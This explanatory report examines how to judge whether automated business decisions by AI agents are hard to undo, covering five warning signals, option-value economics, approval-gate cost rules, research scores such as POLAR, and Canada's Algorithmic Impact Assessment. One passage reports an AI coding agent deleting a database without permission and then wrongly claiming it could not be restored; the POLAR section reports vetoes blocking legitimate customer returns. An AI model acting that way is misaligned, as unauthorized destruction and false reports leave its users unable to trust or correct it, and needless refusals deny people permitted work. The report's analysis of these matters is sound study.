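# How to judge whether an automated business decision is hard to undo

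## What it means for an automated decision to be hard to undo

Companies use software to make and carry out decisions such as approving a refund, paying an invoice or closing an account. When a decision turns out to be wrong, the company can sometimes put everything back as it was, but in other cases no later step removes the effect. This difference matters when a company decides which actions its software may take alone and which should stop at an approval gate, where they wait for a person's consent.

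Suppose an online marketplace looks for fraud with an agent, an AI system that can act through connected software, for example by sending an email or changing a record. The agent finds an odd run of returns at one shop and tags the seller's account for review. It finds a similar pattern at a second shop and suspends the seller. Each of these is one tool call, a single action taken through the connected software. In the code, the two calls may look almost identical, each with a function name, an account number and a new value. *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026), an essay on agent design, criticizes tool interfaces in general for not marking the calls that can't be undone.

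If a marketplace's software tags a seller's account by mistake, an employee can delete the tag, and provided nobody has acted on it, the account is exactly as it was before. This is restoration. Lifting a mistaken suspension may also take one click, but by then the listings have been offline for four days and buyers have gone elsewhere. The marketplace can waive fees or pay for the lost sales, which is compensation, a further action that makes up for the first without erasing it. Residual harm is whatever remains after the best available restoration or compensation, in this case perhaps the loss of regular customers who never return. An action is irreversible to the degree that it leaves residual harm or costs too much to undo in the time available.

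*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint that sorts tool calls by how far they allow recovery, sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already have the power to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. The suspension fails the third as soon as one buyer finds the shop gone.

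Compensation predates AI agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that change course partway through a task, traces it to the "saga", a pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that counteracts it if the job later fails. The paper also separates an agent's working memory, which a programmer can always roll back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, where recovery depends on what the agent did. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces, gives everyday examples. Clearing a draft text field leaves nothing behind, and a cancellation message can offset a mistaken notification, but a completed financial settlement counts as irreversible.

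### Severity, error and permission are separate matters

Severity is how much harm a wrong action does, and irreversibility is how much of that harm remains after someone tries to repair it. Actions often rate high on one and low on the other. TinyFish's *What Rollback Doesn't Return*, an article in a software vendor's magazine, compares an air ticket with an email. A traveller can cancel a four-figure ticket without penalty for a full day if departure is more than a week away. Gmail lets a sender undo a free message for at most 30 seconds. A company that requires human review only for expensive actions would therefore review the ticket but not the email, even though the email is harder to undo.

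How hard a decision is to undo is separate from how likely it is to be wrong. An agent that sorts support messages by topic might get one in ten wrong, and staff would just move them. An agent that files tax returns might make a mistake only once in a thousand, but the tax authority would already have that return. Waghmare and Sufi's classes describe a call that succeeds exactly as requested, so they don't take the chance of a malfunction into account. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, also treats competence at a task and the ability to recover from mistakes as separate things to measure. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a practitioner's cheat sheet, recommends approval for actions with no quick undo "however sure the AI sounds".

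Whether an action was authorized is a separate question from how severe it is or whether it can be undone. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, reported that an AI coding tool from Replit had deleted a database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Replit later reversed the deletion from saved checkpoints, so the action was unauthorized and severe but recoverable. The agent had told Lemkin that restoration was impossible, which a Replit spokesperson attributed to hallucination, so an agent's own account of what it can undo is weak evidence. An authorized action can also be hard to undo. For example, an accounts agent with full authority to pay suppliers can send money to the wrong one, and having had that authority doesn't help recover the money.

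### A matter of degree

According to *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool calls, classical research on automated planning counted an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions could restore the starting state. This yes-or-no test leaves out most of what matters to a business, such as whether only a bank can carry out the sequence or whether it takes three months. *POLAR* says later work treated reversibility as a matter of degree.

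Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five grades by how hard they are to undo. The first grade covers calls with no outside effect, and the second covers calls after which the responsible party can restore the earlier state. The third covers calls that a known further action can compensate for at a bounded cost. The fourth covers calls whose recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. The fifth covers calls whose effects nobody can recall or compensate for, including any deliberate disclosure to outsiders.

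How hard a decision is to undo often depends on who must undo it. The marketplace can lift its own suspension, but it cannot order a buyer to come back. Devvret Rishi of the software company Rubrik made a similar point to IT Brew about bank transfers and anything else outside the firm. Cost matters too, and *Revisable by Design* counts an action as irreversible when compensation exists but its cost is prohibitive. If an agent wrongly refunds eight dollars, the firm could in principle recover the money but never will, because the letter to the customer costs more than the refund.

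An automated decision also has a correction window, which is the time between the action and the point after which a human can no longer prevent its harm. *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) defines "effectively irreversible harm" as harm for which "restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within governance-relevant time horizons". Functional equivalence requires less than exact restoration, since the seller's business need only work as well as it did before. The paper is concerned with society-wide harms (synthetic misinformation, AI-generated defamation and the displacement of workers), for which the relevant timescale is that of government action. A suspended seller may have only until next month's rent is due.

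The grade also depends on preparation. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for several agents working on shared data, gives every tool three parts. The first runs just before the action and saves whatever a reversal will need, the second performs the action, and the third can restore the old state. The saving has to come first because some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. For example, once an agent has deleted a database, the system cannot reconstruct it without a copy. Even with this preparation, *CoAgent* lists external email and executed payments as operations that cannot be reversed at all. A firm can also choose a gentler action where one is available. The security cheat sheet, for instance, suggests having the AI disable unused firewall rules rather than delete them.

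### The five signals

A manager who sets up an approval gate can rarely calculate residual harm in advance. However, five features of an action give some warning of that harm, and someone can check for all five before the action happens.

| Signal | Test question | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | Does the action reach people or bodies outside the firm, including regulators? | An agent emails a price list to a customer. |
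| Status change | Does the action alter what a person or firm counts as, or is entitled to, in somebody's records? | An agent marks a borrower as in default. |
| Financial commitment | Does the action bind the firm or another party to a payment, contract or promise? | An agent accepts a supplier's quote for 500 chairs. |
| Cascade | Will the action set off further automatic actions? | An agent sets a stock count to zero, and other systems delist the product and reorder it. |
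| Latency | Is the correction window too short for a person to detect the mistake and repair it? | An agent releases an instant bank transfer at night. |

The externality signal is based on the fact that a firm controls its own records but not what other people remember, forward or file. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* notes that a firm can usually recover from the mistakes of an agent confined to mailboxes and file servers, even if that means an embarrassing apology. The author is more concerned about agents in core operations once they connect to other companies' systems. The signal covers regulators because a firm can amend a mistaken filing but can't make the regulator forget the first version.

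Status change is also called "identity change", which can mislead because in information technology identity usually means login credentials. Here it means a recorded standing or entitlement, such as dismissed, banned, insured or in default. A ban changes what a person may do and may lead others to treat them differently, while a new password changes how they prove who they are. The security cheat sheet lists disabling an account among the changes that an AI can undo on its own. The AI can restore the setting, which undoes nearly everything for an employee locked out for ten minutes but only the smallest part of what changed for the suspended seller. Data protection law has its own tests for such cases, and ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, refers to people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects.

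Financial commitments include promises as well as payments. An agent that tells a customer "we will replace it free of charge" has moved no money, but the customer may now rely on the offer. Small sums also need attention because many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss, as ITWeb points out in an article on accountability for agents.

In a cascade, the first action may cause trouble even if it can be fully reversed. Correcting the stock count does not cancel the reorder it triggered. Someone has to discover each further action and repair it separately. *Remediation*, an essay on what to do after an agent goes wrong, applies the same concern to agents that only gather information, because people and downstream software may act on a wrong finding.

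The latency signal concerns how much time there is to correct a decision, rather than how fast the agent works. Better Markets' *When the Machine Decides Liability* observes that an agent can act in milliseconds, and that human review is useless if the reviewer must veto a decision faster than they can read it. But if the firm holds a payment until the next afternoon, a reviewer has ample time to stop it, even if the agent decided on it in a millisecond. An email leaves almost no time for correction once it is sent, even if the agent worked slowly.

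### Where the list comes from

No known published source presents these five signals as a set; they come from business practice and law. The closest published list is in Valente (2026), *The Interposition Problem*, a contributor's post on the European Commission's Futurium site and not EU policy. Valente sorts an agent's actions by reversibility, the size of the consequences, "identity valence" and whether there is time for meaningful human review. The last is close to the latency signal. Identity valence is less like status change than it sounds, because it concerns whether an action expresses something essential about the agent's user, while status change usually concerns the person on the receiving end. Valente also treats reversibility as one of four inputs, whereas the five signals are meant to help someone estimate it.

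Other schemes partly overlap with the five signals. The security cheat sheet divides actions into read, write, send, spend and delete, and "send" and "spend" roughly match externality and financial commitment. GitLab's company playbook, *Decide where human judgment stays*, sorts work by stakes and reversibility, as does the paper *Agentic Accountability*, which assigns actions to four tiers of human oversight. MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* uses ambiguity and risk instead. None of these schemes validates the five signals as a set, so each signal needs separate evidence.

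A well-known earlier version of this distinction in management comes from Amazon's shareholder letter for 2015, in which Jeff Bezos, its founder, divided decisions into one-way and two-way doors. One-way doors, or Type 1 decisions, are consequential and irreversible or nearly so, and he wanted managers to make them slowly and with wide consultation. He wanted capable individuals or small groups to make Type 2 decisions, the two-way doors, quickly because they can be changed. He worried mainly about excess caution, writing that large organisations tend to use the slow Type 1 process for Type 2 decisions, which makes them slower and less inventive. In a footnote on the opposite mistake, he supposed that companies which habitually rush Type 1 decisions fail before they grow large, and he acknowledged some survivorship bias.

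A later letter to Amazon's shareholders describes a one-way door as "quite difficult (if not impossible)" to walk back through, which allows for degrees of difficulty. *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* accepts Bezos's instinct but argues that two categories are too coarse for software. It proposes four tiers, starting with free and instant undo.

### From recommending to acting

Bezos was writing about people, who could pause before a decision and ask whether it could be undone. People can still do this when business software only recommends, though the software may weaken that check. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader describes recruiters and credit officers who still approve each decision after a system has ranked the options and set the default. He cites OECD figures that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025. Those figures cover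 every kind of AI use, so they don't show how many firms let AI act rather than only recommend.

When software carries out its own decision, employees have no time to stop it unless someone builds in a pause. An ITWeb article describes a hypothetical agent that reads a complaint, interprets the returns policy, pays the refund and closes the case within seconds. Finance then discovers that the purchase fell outside the refund window and that the customer never returned the item. If the agent had only recommended the refund, an employee could have declined it. Now the company has to ask the customer to return the money for a case already marked as resolved.

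## Theory: why an irreversible action deserves extra caution

An agent that pays a refund within seconds gives up the chance to refuse it if evidence arrives a day later that the customer never sent the goods back. Economists studied this kind of loss long before software could act by itself, mostly for projects such as roads and factories. They found that an ordinary comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out this loss, which arises when an irreversible action is taken before useful information arrives.

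### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) both set out the argument. Henry's example was a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

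Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for the owner of a piece of land, who can develop it now or leave it alone and decide in a second period. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period the owner learns what each use of the land is worth. An owner who has already developed must take the result, good or bad, while an owner who waited can pick the better use. The option value is the difference between choosing after learning and choosing beforehand on averages:

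$$\text{option value} = E[\max(B_{dev}, B_{pres})] - \max(E[B_{dev}],\, E[B_{pres}])$$

Here $B_{dev}$ and $B_{pres}$ are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving, and $E$ is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. The difference is never negative, because an owner who has learned the facts can always make the same choice as before and will sometimes make a better one. Fisher measures the benefits in money, so the result doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

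The OECD, which uses the older name "quasi-option value", lists a chance to learn as a necessary element, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. Holding a refund overnight helps only if new information will arrive by morning, such as the warehouse's scan of the returned parcel. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the owner developed the land. Some business information comes only from acting. If a firm can learn how customers react to an offer only by sending it, the firm gains nothing by waiting, but it could send the offer to twenty customers first.

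Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the idea to business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that firms mostly can't get their money back once they have invested but can often delay investing. In the model from their 1994 book, as Fisher summarizes it, a firm can pay a sunk cost $I$ for a factory that makes one widget per period forever. The widget's price will rise or fall next period and then stay there. The standard rule is to build if the expected present value of the income, $V_0$, exceeds $I$, which gives a payoff of $\max(V_0 - I, 0)$. A firm that may also wait one period has the payoff

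$$\max\left(V_0 - I,\ \frac{E[\max(V_1 - I,\, 0)]}{1+r}\right)$$

where $V_1$ is the value of the factory once the firm knows the new price, and $r$ is the interest rate. By waiting, the firm loses a period's income but avoids building just before the price collapses. The gap between the two payoffs is the value of being able to postpone. Dixit and Pindyck compare it to a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price without any duty to do so.

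### A worked example

Suppose a purchasing agent proposes to move a firm to a new supplier under a binding contract. The move gains $10,000 with probability 0.7 and loses $20,000 with probability 0.3. An employee could first call the supplier's other customers, which costs $1,000 and reveals for certain how the move would turn out. Alternatively, the contract might have an exit clause that lets the firm undo a bad move at a total cost of $2,000.

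| Choice | If the supplier is good (0.7) | If the supplier is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now, no exit clause | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Check first, sign only if good | 9 | −1 | 6 |
| Sign now, with exit clause | 10 | −2 | 6.4 |

Without an exit clause, signing now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a manager who looks only at averages would approve it. Checking first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, because the firm never signs with a bad supplier. An exit clause changes only the cost of undoing a mistake, cutting the loss from 20 to 2. Signing now is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, which is more than the 6 from checking first, so the check is no longer worth its cost.

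In this example, the information and the right to postpone are both worth 6 before the firm pays for the call. Fisher claimed that the environmental and business versions of option value are always equivalent. Mensink and Requate disagreed in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, arguing that the business version also includes the value of postponement itself, which is unrelated to uncertainty. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that equivalence depends on what the firm would do if it expected to learn nothing. If it would act at once, the business version is smaller by the cost of the delay. For example, if waiting costs the purchasing firm 0.5 in lost production, the information is still worth 6 but the right to postpone is worth only 5.5. A company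 that sets up an approval gate therefore has to count the cost of the delay as well as the reviewer's wages.

### When human review is worth its cost

The example leads to a general rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is wrong, $G$ the gain if it is right, and $c$ the full cost of a check, including delay. Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong action after the best available repair, so that it includes both the cost of the repair and any residual harm. Acting now is worth $(1-p)G - pL$, and checking first is worth $(1-p)G - c$. The check is better than acting now if $c$ is less than $pL$. It must also be better than dropping the action altogether, which requires $c$ to be less than $(1-p)G$. So a reliable check pays if

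$$c < \min\big(pL,\ (1-p)G\big)$$

Without the exit clause, $pL$ is 0.3 × 20 = 6, far above the check's cost of 1. With the clause, it is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is too little to justify the check. The check breaks even at a loss of about 3.3.

Under this rule, irreversibility alone doesn't justify a review. Without an exit clause, a bad supplier would mean a loss of 20, but if only one supplier in a hundred were bad, $pL$ would be 0.2 and the firm should sign without the check. At that loss, the check is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%.

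Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer catches a share $s$ of the wrong actions and blocks a share $f$ of the right ones, review is better than acting now if $spL - f(1-p)G$ exceeds $c$. A reviewer who catches half the bad suppliers and turns away a tenth of the good ones is worth 3 − 0.7 = 2.3, more than the cost of 1. A reviewer who approves nearly everything and catches a tenth of the bad suppliers is worth 0.6, less than the cost.

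The exit clause also helps only if the firm notices that the supplier is bad while the clause still applies. If the probability of this is $k$, the average loss from a bad supplier is $2k + 20(1-k)$, and signing at once is better than checking only if $k$ is above roughly 93%. An undo option that people use in time in 90% of cases would therefore not be good enough here. In practice, the harm may also grow before anyone notices.

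The rule also depends on whose losses go into $L$. When a marketplace wrongly suspends a seller, the seller may bear most of the harm. A marketplace that counts only its own lost fees will review too few suspensions. This is one reason to treat effects on outsiders as a separate signal.

### Relative reachability

AI researchers met the same problem when they tried to design agents that complete a task without damaging their surroundings, and without anyone having to list every possible kind of damage in advance. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) subtract a penalty from the reward that an agent learns from. The penalty depends on how far the current state departs from a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. It should be large enough to make the agent walk around a vase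 but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

They first define the reachability $R(x; y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$. In its simplest form this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from $x$ to $y$. (In another form, states that take longer to reach count for less.) An obvious penalty is then one minus the reachability of the baseline from the present state. However, this penalty hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the loss over all possible states:

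$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $s'_t$ the baseline, and $|S|$ the number of possible states. For example, a firm with two customer records, each either intact or permanently deleted, has four possible states. With both records intact, the agent can still reach all four. If it deletes one record, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it deletes both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75. The simpler penalty would be 1 in both cases.

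Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in small grid worlds. In one, a box stood between the agent and its goal. The agent could take a short route that pushed the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one that left the box movable. Agents with the simpler penalty took the short route whichever baseline the researchers used, while those with relative reachability took the longer one.

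The exact measure isn't practical outside such toy worlds, because it compares every pair of states. It also gives every state the same weight, so losing a spam folder could count as much as losing the customer database. The researchers suggest weights that reflect what people value. Option value already does this, since it weighs a lost possibility by how likely someone is to want it and how much it would then be worth.

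### The reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* avoids listing states and sorts an agent's tools into four classes. An idempotent action (I) leaves the outside world as it was. A reversible action (R) allows exact restoration, a compensable action (K) allows only compensation, and an irreversible action (X) allows neither at an acceptable cost. The reversibility ratio of a task $T$ is the share of its available tools, $A_T$, that fall into the first two classes:

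$$\rho(T) = \frac{|\{a \in A_T : \text{class}(a) \in \{I, R\}\}|}{|A_T|}$$

An agent that handles refund requests might have these five tools.

| Tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | I | Changes nothing |
| Draft a reply | R | The agent can delete the draft |
| Change the case status | R | The agent can change it back |
| Email the reply | K | The agent can send a correction |
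| Pay the refund | X | The payment settles |

Three of the five are in class I or R, so the ratio is 0.6.

The paper's main thesis is that better planning cannot make an agent's past actions easier to undo, because a better planner cannot unsend an email. Only different tools can, such as a payment tool with a cancellation period. That seems right, but the ratio is a crude measure of how hard an agent's actions are to undo. According to the paper, a run of $n$ calls will on average contain at least $(1-\rho)n$ calls that are hard to undo, or four in a run of ten for the refund agent. This holds only if the agent uses the tools whose effects are hard to undo at least in proportion to their number. An agent that makes seven lookups, writes a draft, changes the status and sends one email has made only one call that is hard to undo. A firm could also raise the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 by adding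 five more lookup tools, without making the refund any easier to recover.

The order of steps is more useful for placing an approval gate. One of the paper's test tasks is planning an event in 15 steps. The first eight are searches and drafts, the ninth sends out a proposal, and the last two are payments. Counting steps instead of tools gives 8/15, or about 0.53, but the order shows a manager that the agent can work without interruption until the ninth step.

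### POLAR's graded score

*POLAR* scores individual tool calls before the agent makes them. For each tool that changes something, a human expert first writes down how its effects could be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, the system searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1.

| Tier | Relation | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
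| T1 | Another tool reverses the effect exactly | $w$ |
| T2 | The effect is reversible if a stated condition holds now | $w$ if it holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates, at a known kind of loss | $w(1 - w_{loss})$ |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The effect reaches the outside world | 0 |

The weight $w$ is the expert's confidence in the entry, and $w_{loss}$ is the size of the loss, such as a cancellation fee. With $w$ = 0.95 and $w_{loss}$ = 0.1, a T3 step scores 0.855. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings the sequence's score to zero. In the tests, the system vetoed any call that scored below 0.80.

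The researchers ran six language models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The veto raised the average task reward in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models often did worse, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the retail tasks. This is probably because the system blocked returns and exchanges for their outside effects, although customers may legitimately ask for both.

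Even the airline gains may have little to do with the scoring. In another test, the researchers removed every tier except T1, which has no entries for the airline, so the system refused nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with all the reversible tiers, so a rule of refusing everything would apparently have done as well. The reward measures completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless. The results therefore do not support refusing actions just because they are hard to undo. *POLAR* also includes a mode that asks the user for consent, which is closer to an approval gate, but has no reliable results for it.

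### Can a firm judge reversibility from the tools alone?

*Revisable by Design* describes its ratio as fixed by the choice of tools and "known before execution begins". If so, a firm could grade each tool once, when it installs the agent, without checking individual calls.

The paper's own examples count against this. It lists creating and deleting a file as reversible, but deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. An agent may use the same delete tool for both, and whether the deletion is reversible depends on whether a copy exists. Similarly, a payment is irreversible once it has settled, but the firm may be able to cancel it before then. *POLAR* builds this dependence into its T2 tier, where the system has to check a condition against the current records. For the airline, this tier covers changes to a booking's baggage.

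The content of the call also matters. The same email tool can send a lunch menu to a colleague or a wrong filing to a regulator. Some facts don't exist yet when the agent acts. For example, a firm that suspends a shop can't know in advance whether a buyer will visit in the next hour, and such a visit would make exact restoration impossible.

The claim holds at the extremes, since a read-only tool never changes anything and a tool that always sends something outside the firm always carries some risk of residual harm. For tools in between, a firm can start with the worst grade that any use of the tool could deserve, then lower it for a particular call if a check of the current records supports doing so. The grade is still a prediction. The undo sequence in *POLAR* is a hypothesis about recovery because the system never runs it, and tests of actual recovery are a separate kind of evidence.

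### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The main objection to extra caution is that waiting can also be irreversible. If a bank's agent suspects that a payment is fraudulent and waits for a person to confirm it, the money may be gone before anyone looks. Delaying a recall notice or a bid with a deadline can be irreversible too.

Economic theory also accounts for the cost of waiting. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a decision may be irreversible. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information from waiting. Under this rule, the firm should act immediately if delay is expensive enough.

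Krakovna and colleagues ran into the same mistake when choosing a baseline. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline for relative reachability, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the person's meal would have been an irreversible change. A business agent with a similar penalty might obstruct a customer who wants to close an account. The researchers got better results by comparing each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that moment. But doing nothing can also cause harm, as when an agent is driving on a winding road and the car will crash if the agent stops steering. With the crash as the baseline, the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but the researchers acknowledge that such a default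 is hard to define for tasks in general.

An approval gate also needs a default for the time until a reviewer answers. The default should be whichever has the lower expected loss, acting or waiting. Suppose a payment of $1,000 will leave a bank in ten minutes, the chance of fraud is 20%, and the bank can't recover the money afterwards. A review takes an hour, costs $5 and always gives the right answer. Letting the payment go has an expected loss of $200. Asking for a review without holding the payment raises that to $205, because the answer comes too late. If the bank holds the payment during the review, and an hour's delay costs a genuine customer $10, the expected loss is $5 + 0.8 × $10 = $13. The hold is the right default here, and the agent should be free to place it without asking anyone.

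The answer changes if the delay does lasting harm. If a genuine customer would miss a deadline and lose $400, the hold has an expected cost of $5 + 0.8 × $400 = $325, and letting the payment go through is better. In that case, a reviewer who could answer within the ten minutes would be worth up to $200.

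## How official rules grade reversibility

A government that regulates automated decisions has to grade many different systems by one rule, unlike a bank, which can estimate the losses itself when deciding whether to hold a payment. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire that gives points for decisions that are hard to reverse. The European Union uses reversibility as one of the criteria for adding to its list of high-risk AI systems. Both methods grade a whole system in advance, whereas an approval gate deals with one action at a time.

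### How Canada calculates a score

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that makes or supports decisions about their clients, such as who gets a work permit. Private firms don't have to, but anyone may reuse the questionnaire under an open licence. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (dated 28 May 2026), describes 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to manage the risk.

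The department adds up its risk points to get a raw score of at most 169. If it also has at least 80% of the 77 possible mitigation points (62 or more), it deducts 15% from the raw score. It then divides the score by 169, and the resulting percentage determines the impact level.

Duties depend on the level. The table combines the percentages with the descriptions and duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which makes the assessment compulsory.

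| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical impacts | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Same as Level I |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Same as Level III |

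The step from Level II to Level III therefore works much like an approval gate. Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's consultation draft from November 2024, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV. The 2026 guidance still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

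The deduction can move a system across that line. Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and so Level III. With 62 points for mitigation, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 duties, a human would no longer have to make the final decision.

Many of the measures that earn a department mitigation points, such as consulting colleagues, keeping audit trails and assessing privacy, don't make a decision easier to undo. An older version of the questionnaire gave two points for having a way to challenge decisions and two for letting staff override the system, out of a possible 46. A department could reach the 80% mark without either, and could then remove the human check from a decision because its paperwork was good, even though the decision was as hard to undo as before.

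### How much the reversibility questions count

Two published assessments from that older version, 0.10.0, contain the exact questions. One question is "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?", and the answer "Reversible" scores one point. The other is "How long will impacts from the decision last?" Impacts that are "most likely to be brief" score one point, and impacts that may last for months score two.

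Neither department chose a harsher answer, but the point totals allow an estimate of how much one would have added to the score. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, from 2024 or before, gives a maximum of 42 points for the impact questions. Three yes-or-no questions account for 10 of these, leaving 32 for eight graded questions, including the two on reversibility and duration. If all eight have the same maximum, the worst answer to each is worth four points.

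On that estimate, a reversible, brief decision scores 2 points and an irreversible, perpetual one scores 8. The 6-point difference is 4.8% of the old maximum of 126, or 3.6% of the current maximum if the points have stayed the same. Each level covers about 25 percentage points, so the answers on reversibility and duration can change a system's level only when it is close to a boundary.

The directive's descriptions put a decision with permanent and irreversible effects at Level IV. But if the department reported only those two things, the decision would score about 6% of the old maximum, which is Level I. It reaches Level IV only if the department also reports many other risks.

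Some of those other risks have little to do with harm. In the older version, a department got four points for using personal information, four for drawing on several data sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. On the estimate above, each counted as much as irreversibility. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, explains that the secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. The weights are therefore policy judgements, not measurements of harm.

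The government has since enlarged the questionnaire, mostly by asking more about the software.

| Risk area | Earlier maximum | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 55 |
| Total | 126 | 169 |

The impact area, which includes reversibility, fell slightly from 33% of the total to 31%. The earlier guidance page distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" up to "irreversible and perpetual". On the 2026 page, levels "also vary" with duration and reversibility, along with the system's context and the risks of its data. The new wording describes the scoring more accurately, because reversibility never decided the level under the old version either.

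### What two departments answered

The immigration department, IRCC, assessed two tools that sort work permit applications. The tools can find that a routine applicant is eligible, but they can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision on every application. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the tools a raw score of 52, or 41% of the old maximum, which is Level II. The mitigation score was 35, two points too low to qualify for the deduction.

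IRCC scored the impacts as reversible, lasting months, with some effects that might linger. It explained that refused applicants have 90 days to re-apply and can ask the Federal Court to review the refusal, and that it approves many people it has refused before. These are good reasons to think that someone can eventually get a permit, but the delay may still harm them, since an employer may have filled the job in the meantime.

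IRCC's answers also switch between two different decisions. It reported that the stakes were very high, which fits the decision to grant or refuse a permit. It then reported little to no impact on people's economic interests, because the tools themselves don't refuse anyone. Its answer about duration is about refusals again. A firm grading an agent could easily make the same mistake unless it first decides whether it is grading the agent's own step or the decision that step leads to.

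If IRCC had called the impacts irreversible and perpetual, its score would have risen from 52 to 57 under the estimated weights. That is 45% of the maximum, which is still Level II.

The second assessment concerns Employment Insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. This has produced about 300,000 pieces of work a year since 2013 and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the program could close cases where the model predicted no change. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw score of 30, or 24% of the old maximum, just inside Level I.

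On the two questions, the department answered that the impacts were reversible and brief. The worst answers to both would have raised the score to about 36, or 29%, which is Level II. The department would then have needed an outside expert's review and a public notice that it was using the system.

The department's explanation doesn't support its answer that the impacts were reversible and brief. It wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on important cases, which doesn't explain how a claimant would recover a missed payment. It gave the same paragraph as its reason for expecting little effect on rights, equality and privacy.

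Elsewhere, the department describes the worst case as a claimant who is owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. Officers can still correct the mistake, because they recalculate whenever a client asks about a file, and staff make random checks. But a claimant who doesn't know that the program has closed the recalculation has little reason to ask. The rules that applied to this assessment required no notice at Level I. Scoring the mistake as easy to reverse therefore also removed one way a claimant might have found out about it. The 2024 draft would have required notice at every level and recourse that is "timely, effective, and easy to access".

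These two assessments show that a department can answer "reversible" on an official form without convincingly explaining who would notice a mistake, and when. Two assessments are too few to show how departments usually answer.

### When the answer is unknown

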